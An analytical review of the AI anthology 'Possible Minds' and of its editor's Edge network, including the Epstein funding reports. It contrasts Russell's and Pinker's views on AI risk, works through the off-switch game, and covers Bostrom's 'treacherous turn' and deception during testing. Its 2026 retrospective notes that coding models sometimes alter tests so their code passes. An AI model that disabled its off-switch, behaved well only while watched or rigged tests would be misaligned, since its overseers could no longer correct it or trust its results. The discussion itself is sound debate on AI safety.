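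Selinger's criticism still holds in part, because the contributors described corporate power more often than they proposed to limit it. Russell even relied on the market, writing that if one badly designed domestic robot cooked the family cat, the whole industry would be out of business. Customers can punish a company for that because they can see the harm and know whose robot did it, but the loss of privacy that Brooks described is gradual, and people agree to it in contracts they do not read. Selinger similarly argued that people get used to facial recognition when it unlocks a phone or tags a photograph, and then find it harder to oppose when the police use it. He was also unhappy that Brockman gave the final chapter to Wolfram. Wolfram expected people mostly to follow AIs' advice because it would be better than their own, and Selinger wanted to know who would profit from that advice.

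### How Edge chose its circle

Brockman described his method in an interview that *A Plus* printed with its review. He was curious about DeepMind and arranged a dinner in London so that Demis Hassabis could talk to David Deutsch. About ten people came, including McEwan and the film director Terry Gilliam. Brockman said that many of them had "nothing to do with computing" but "a lot to say about reality". The Deep Thinking Project grew through meetings like this. Selinger supposed that contributors also needed enough honours to be household names or nearly so.

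Evgeny Morozov, a technology writer who was then a client of Brockman's agency, explained the business logic in The New Republic. Brockman's network became more valuable as its members began to deal with one another directly, and more attractive as it came to include a wider mix of scientists, billionaires, artists and novelists, who each had something the others lacked. Such a network will include many occupations, but nothing in it favours people without fame, money or an introduction. Morozov named Pinker and Dennett among Brockman's clients, so Brockman chose some of the book's authors from people his agency already represented.

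Morozov also stopped answering Edge's annual questions after 2013, partly because Brockman insisted that respondents avoid politics. There is no evidence that Brockman imposed this rule on *Possible Minds*, and Brooks's essay suggests that he did not. The rule may still have affected the book, since writers put off by it would have been less likely to be in Brockman's circle when he commissioned the book.

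BuzzFeed News found in 2019 that men made up 80 per cent of the more than 900 contributors listed on Edge's website. The book had three women among its 25 contributors, fewer than one would expect from that list. However, 25 names drawn at random from a list with the same proportion of men would include three women or fewer about 23 per cent of the time, so the difference is too small to show that Brockman favoured men within Edge. The 2018 conference had nearly the same proportion of women as the book, with two among its fifteen listed speakers.

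Jeffrey Epstein's money helped to fund Brockman's circle. Edge's tax filings do not connect him with the book, but the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch (2026) reported that newly released files show Brockman discussing Epstein's funding of a conference tied to a book of science essays. Kutz (2026), in the news site The 19th, described emails from 2018 in which Epstein objected to two women on the guest list for a Connecticut retreat. Brockman defended their inclusion and wondered whether Epstein should stay away. Neither report establishes that Epstein paid for the event, and Edge's list of participants does not include him. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents* (2025), the committee published 20,000 pages from Epstein's estate in November 2025. The release includes a draft of *Possible Minds*, which implies nothing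 about the people who wrote the essays. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Epstein and the moral rot of US public intellectuals*, noted that by no means everyone in Brockman's circle had connections with Epstein.

Ball described that orbit as "almost entirely white males of a certain age". He also credited Brockman with rejecting the idea that women lacked the intellect to take part. In the 2018 emails, Brockman gave a commercial reason for including women as well, saying that no publisher would now buy such a book by twenty-five men and no women. Such pressure can rule out an all-male book, but it gives an editor little reason to include many more women than publishers require.

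## Did the book explain AI risk as well as Bostrom's and Russell's books?

*Possible Minds* contains good short arguments by Stuart Russell that advanced AI could be disastrous and by Steven Pinker that it probably won't be, but neither man answers the other. *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* explain the danger better because Bostrom and Russell had room to raise and answer objections. The anthology is easier to read, though, and its sceptics make their own case.

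### Experts who disagree about almost everything

Kelsey Piper reviewed the book for *Vox* on 2 March 2019, together with Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*. She opened by writing that the experts' views had left her "intrigued, fascinated, and alarmed in turn", a passage included in Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019). Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes longer passages. Piper found that nearly all the experts considered three questions critically important: when general AI would arrive, how people would build it and whether it would be dangerous. They disagreed on almost everything else, including basic definitions. In surveys, experts' estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 20 years to two centuries away.

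Piper used Brockman's parable of the blind men and the elephant as a criticism. She wrote that the experts were at best blind men grasping at one elephant, and at worst walking "right into a deadly mistake" because they failed to see their colleagues' very different expectations as a reason for concern.

Disagreement among confident experts means that many of them must be wrong about the timing, though it does not show that AI is dangerous. An outsider cannot easily tell which experts are wrong, and that is a reason to prepare for the early dates even if the later ones seem more likely. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a later version of Piper's point. It treats the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature technical field and advises people to compare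 the arguments on each side. An anthology ought to be a good place to do that, if its authors address the same points.

*Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) suggests that the disagreement did not arise because Brockman mixed computer scientists with physicists and art historians. Ford interviewed people who had shaped AI research, and was confident that almost anyone with a deep knowledge of the field would name a similar group. They were no closer to agreement than Brockman's contributors. According to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*, their average guess for the arrival of AGI was 2099, but that average is not much use, because the two who answered on the record, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, chose 2029 and 2200.

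One advantage of Ford's format was that he could ask everyone the same question, so his readers can at least compare the answers. Brockman let each essayist choose a subject, and his readers often have to work out for themselves whether two essayists disagree or are just writing about different things.

### Russell's argument about the off-switch

Russell's essay, in the manuscript on Epstein Exposed, begins with how engineers normally build AI. They give a machine an objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A machine told to make the oceans less acidic might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, because its objective didn't mention oxygen. Systems that optimise often push variables left out of the objective to extreme values.

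The obvious answer, switching the machine off, may fail because a sufficiently intelligent machine will realise that being off would defeat its objective, whatever that is, and so has a reason to disable the switch. Russell took this point from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The argument does not depend on the machine having a survival instinct or wanting power.

Russell's remedy is the machine Cukier described, which is uncertain what people want and learns it by observing them. He illustrates this with a game between Harriet, a person, and Robby, a robot. Harriet likes paper clips and staples, and her happiness with *p* clips and *s* staples is θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s*. Robby considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The true value is 0.49, so Harriet slightly prefers staples.

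Harriet makes two items while Robby watches, and Robby then makes 90 clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Harriet makes two staples, Robby will reasonably infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, Robby makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. So Harriet does better by teaching Robby than by making what she likes most. Fifty of each is the best outcome for her whenever θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, so making one of each is the right signal when she is nearly indifferent.

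The same uncertainty gives a robot a reason to leave its off-switch alone. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70 per cent chance of helping its owner by 10 units and a 30 per cent chance of harming her by 20. She can tell whether the plan would help or harm her, and will switch the robot off if it would harm her.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (70%) | If the plan is bad (30%) | Expected value to the owner |
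|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and act | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Leave the switch working | +10 | 0 | +7 |

A robot that wants what its owner wants will leave its off switch working, but a robot that was certain of its plan would see no benefit in the switch.

Much depends on the owner's judgement, however. If she sometimes stops good plans and lets bad ones through, the robot in this example should still defer to her unless she is wrong more than about 46 per cent of the time. But if it were 99 per cent sure that its plan was good, it should defer only if she is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. Russell says the machine will never become completely certain, but that may not be enough, because the reason to defer can become very weak well before certainty. He does admit that people are irrational and inconsistent, and that robots would need much better models of human thinking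 to learn from them.

### Pinker's argument that the fears refute themselves

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker separates the fear that AI will want to dominate people from the fear that it will harm them by accident. He answers the first by arguing that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and does not supply the goal itself. People often want to dominate rivals because they evolved through competition, but a machine designed by engineers need not share that history. He adds that an AI could not take over alone, since it would need people to build its processors and connect it to the world.

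Russell's subject is accidental harm. Pinker's example of it is an AI that floods a town while maintaining the water level behind a dam. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting. They require the brilliant but careless engineers whom Cukier mentioned, and also an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. In his view, interpreting a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them.

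Pinker then notes that the rates of fatal accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accidents and changing rules and designs. He expects them to treat AI in the same way, and accuses people who predict disaster of ignoring this history.

In the book's third essay, Russell replies to several common objections. He says that proposing to just switch the machine off is like claiming that AlphaGo is easy to beat because one only has to make the right moves. He also rejects the idea that a machine clever enough to cause trouble would be clever enough to have decent goals, and cites Brooks, though for something Brooks published outside the book. Pinker, in the tenth essay, mentions only "several contributors" who amplify Wiener's worries.

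Readers can piece together part of a debate from this, but Russell does not respond to Pinker's points about testing and accident rates. Pinker traces the desire for dominance to evolution, but does not address the claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, or Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Readers could also easily miss that both think intelligence does not determine goals. Pinker concludes from this that a clever machine need not want power, while Russell concludes that it need not care about people.

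### The replies in the other two books

Russell replied to Pinker in *Human Compatible* (2019), published in October, eight months after the anthology. He quotes Pinker's remark about a brilliant AI making stupid mistakes. He argues that the difficulty is that the machine's goals may not include everything people care about, rather than that it has to balance conflicting goals, which AI systems have long been able to do. A machine with incomplete goals could understand that people object and still have no reason to stop.

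Russell also explains why testing might fail. A machine with a bad objective might do best by deceiving people into thinking the objective was reasonable until it had time to achieve it, so a good test result would be weak evidence of safety. He also argues that Pinker's history supports heeding warnings. A culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could go wrong, so dismissing their warnings because the culture will take care of the problem is like not calling an ambulance because somebody else will.

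In the exchange, Russell also uses the sceptics' intuition to explain his own solution, which he had no occasion to do in the anthology. He concedes that it does seem stupid for a machine to change the colour of the sky and ignore everyone's obvious displeasure. He suggests that people avoid such behaviour because they care about what others want and are aware that they do not fully know what that is, and he proposes to build these two traits into machines.

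Russell is not entirely fair to Pinker, though. He attributes to Pinker the view that calling attention to AI risks is inappropriate and counterproductive, but Pinker's essay is less explicit. Pinker does complain that sowing panic leads to bad policy, though in a passage about terrorism and surveillance. Someone who had read only *Human Compatible* would not know this, and Pinker has no chance to reply there.

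Bostrom had dealt with testing five years earlier. He argued in *Superintelligence* that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, and that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as survival and resources. He then described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people could still correct it, and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. He also looked for the weakness in each of many methods for confining an AI or giving it acceptable goals. An essay of seven to fifteen pages is too short to cover all this.

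Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is long and demanding, and he admitted in the preface that he had tried to make it easy to read and had not quite succeeded. A long argument can also still rest on a bad premise, and readers who doubt that one AI could pull far ahead of everyone else will find many of the later chapters less urgent.

### What the anthology does better

Kirkus recommended *Possible Minds* as an introduction, and it does introduce Russell's position well. His essay has much in common with *Human Compatible*. In both, he describes a bus driver who heads for a cliff and trusts that the fuel will run out first, and he recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The essay also includes the paper-clip game and the off-switch. In an hour, a reader could learn the core of Russell's view from it and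 then read Pinker's case in Pinker's own words.

Brockman also arranged some of the missing replies on stage. Dennett and David Chalmers discussed the book's themes in Brooklyn on 9 March 2019, before an audience of more than 1,200, according to Brockman's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019). Chalmers praised Dennett's essay but doubted that its recommendation was realistic. Dennett wanted AI to work like Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to a person. Chalmers pointed out that Tesla had already added a button that let the car follow the route itself. He expected armies and financial firms to remove people from decision-making too, because people would be too slow.

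Dennett replied that this was "a real and important issue". The two men disagreed over whether people would resist strong incentives to give machines more autonomy. The event's title did not reflect this, since both thought conscious AI was possible. They discovered their disagreement after a few minutes of conversation, and it would not have been obvious from their published positions.

### Signs of influence

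Piper and Mind Matters compared *Possible Minds* with Ford's book. Most reviewers could not have compared it with Russell's *Human Compatible*, which had not yet come out. Selinger's review appeared the same month as Russell's book, but he paired the anthology with Chiang's stories.

The best evidence that the anthology affected the debate is that Russell answered Pinker's essay and cited it twice in his notes. Other signs have more to do with publicity. The podcaster Sam Harris built an episode around the book in April 2019, with Dyson, Gopnik and Russell as guests. *Inc.* included it among ten business books to read that year, according to Brockman's own page for the book. Gopnik (2019) introduced the book to readers of her column in *What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out*, and wrote that neither immortality nor the end of the world seemed terribly likely soon. This publicity shows that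 the book reached people outside the field, but not whether it changed their minds.

### How some of the claims look in late 2026

In his comment for Edge's Possible Minds conference, Daniel Kahneman wrote that somebody in the 1950s asked his teacher, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whether computers would ever understand language. Bar-Hillel said "Never", and immediately explained that he meant at least 50 years. Kahneman thought that statements about what AI "cannot do" were trivial if they described the present, and that nobody had defended them as claims about the next 30 years or so.

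In his essay, Pinker doubted a sudden takeover partly because AI systems at the time could handle only problems that need no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". AI systems now prove major mathematical theorems and complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person days, so that reason no longer holds. Pearl's statement that no learning machine in operation could answer "What if?" questions is also out of date. Language models now answer them routinely, although people dispute how much causal reasoning this involves.

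Pinker's remark about intentions has held up better. Language models usually understand what a user means, and they make the crude misreadings in the Midas stories less often than Russell's examples might suggest. But Russell's distinction between understanding and caring has also held up. A coding model will sometimes alter a test so that its code passes, even when the user plainly wanted a working program. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) still argued that fixed objectives would become less and less tenable in the real world, because people cannot specify them completely and correctly. That argument has held up better than most of the book, probably because it never depended on what AI could do in 2019.

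The dates Piper reported, counted from 2019, range from 2039 to 2219. The later dates now look far too cautious, and Kurzweil's 2029 no longer looks eccentric. Chalmers told the Brooklyn audience that AI would not reach general human intelligence within twenty years, which also looks doubtful. Experts still disagree about what would count as general AI, as they did when Piper complained about definitions. She also noticed that the essayists seemed haunted by the prospect of another "AI winter", a long stall like those that followed earlier waves of enthusiasm, but none has come so far.

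Gopnik's suggestion that programmers could learn from four-year-olds is harder to judge. AI systems now write, calculate and program much better than any small child. But they train on far more text than a child could hear, and a four-year-old still learns a lot from very little.
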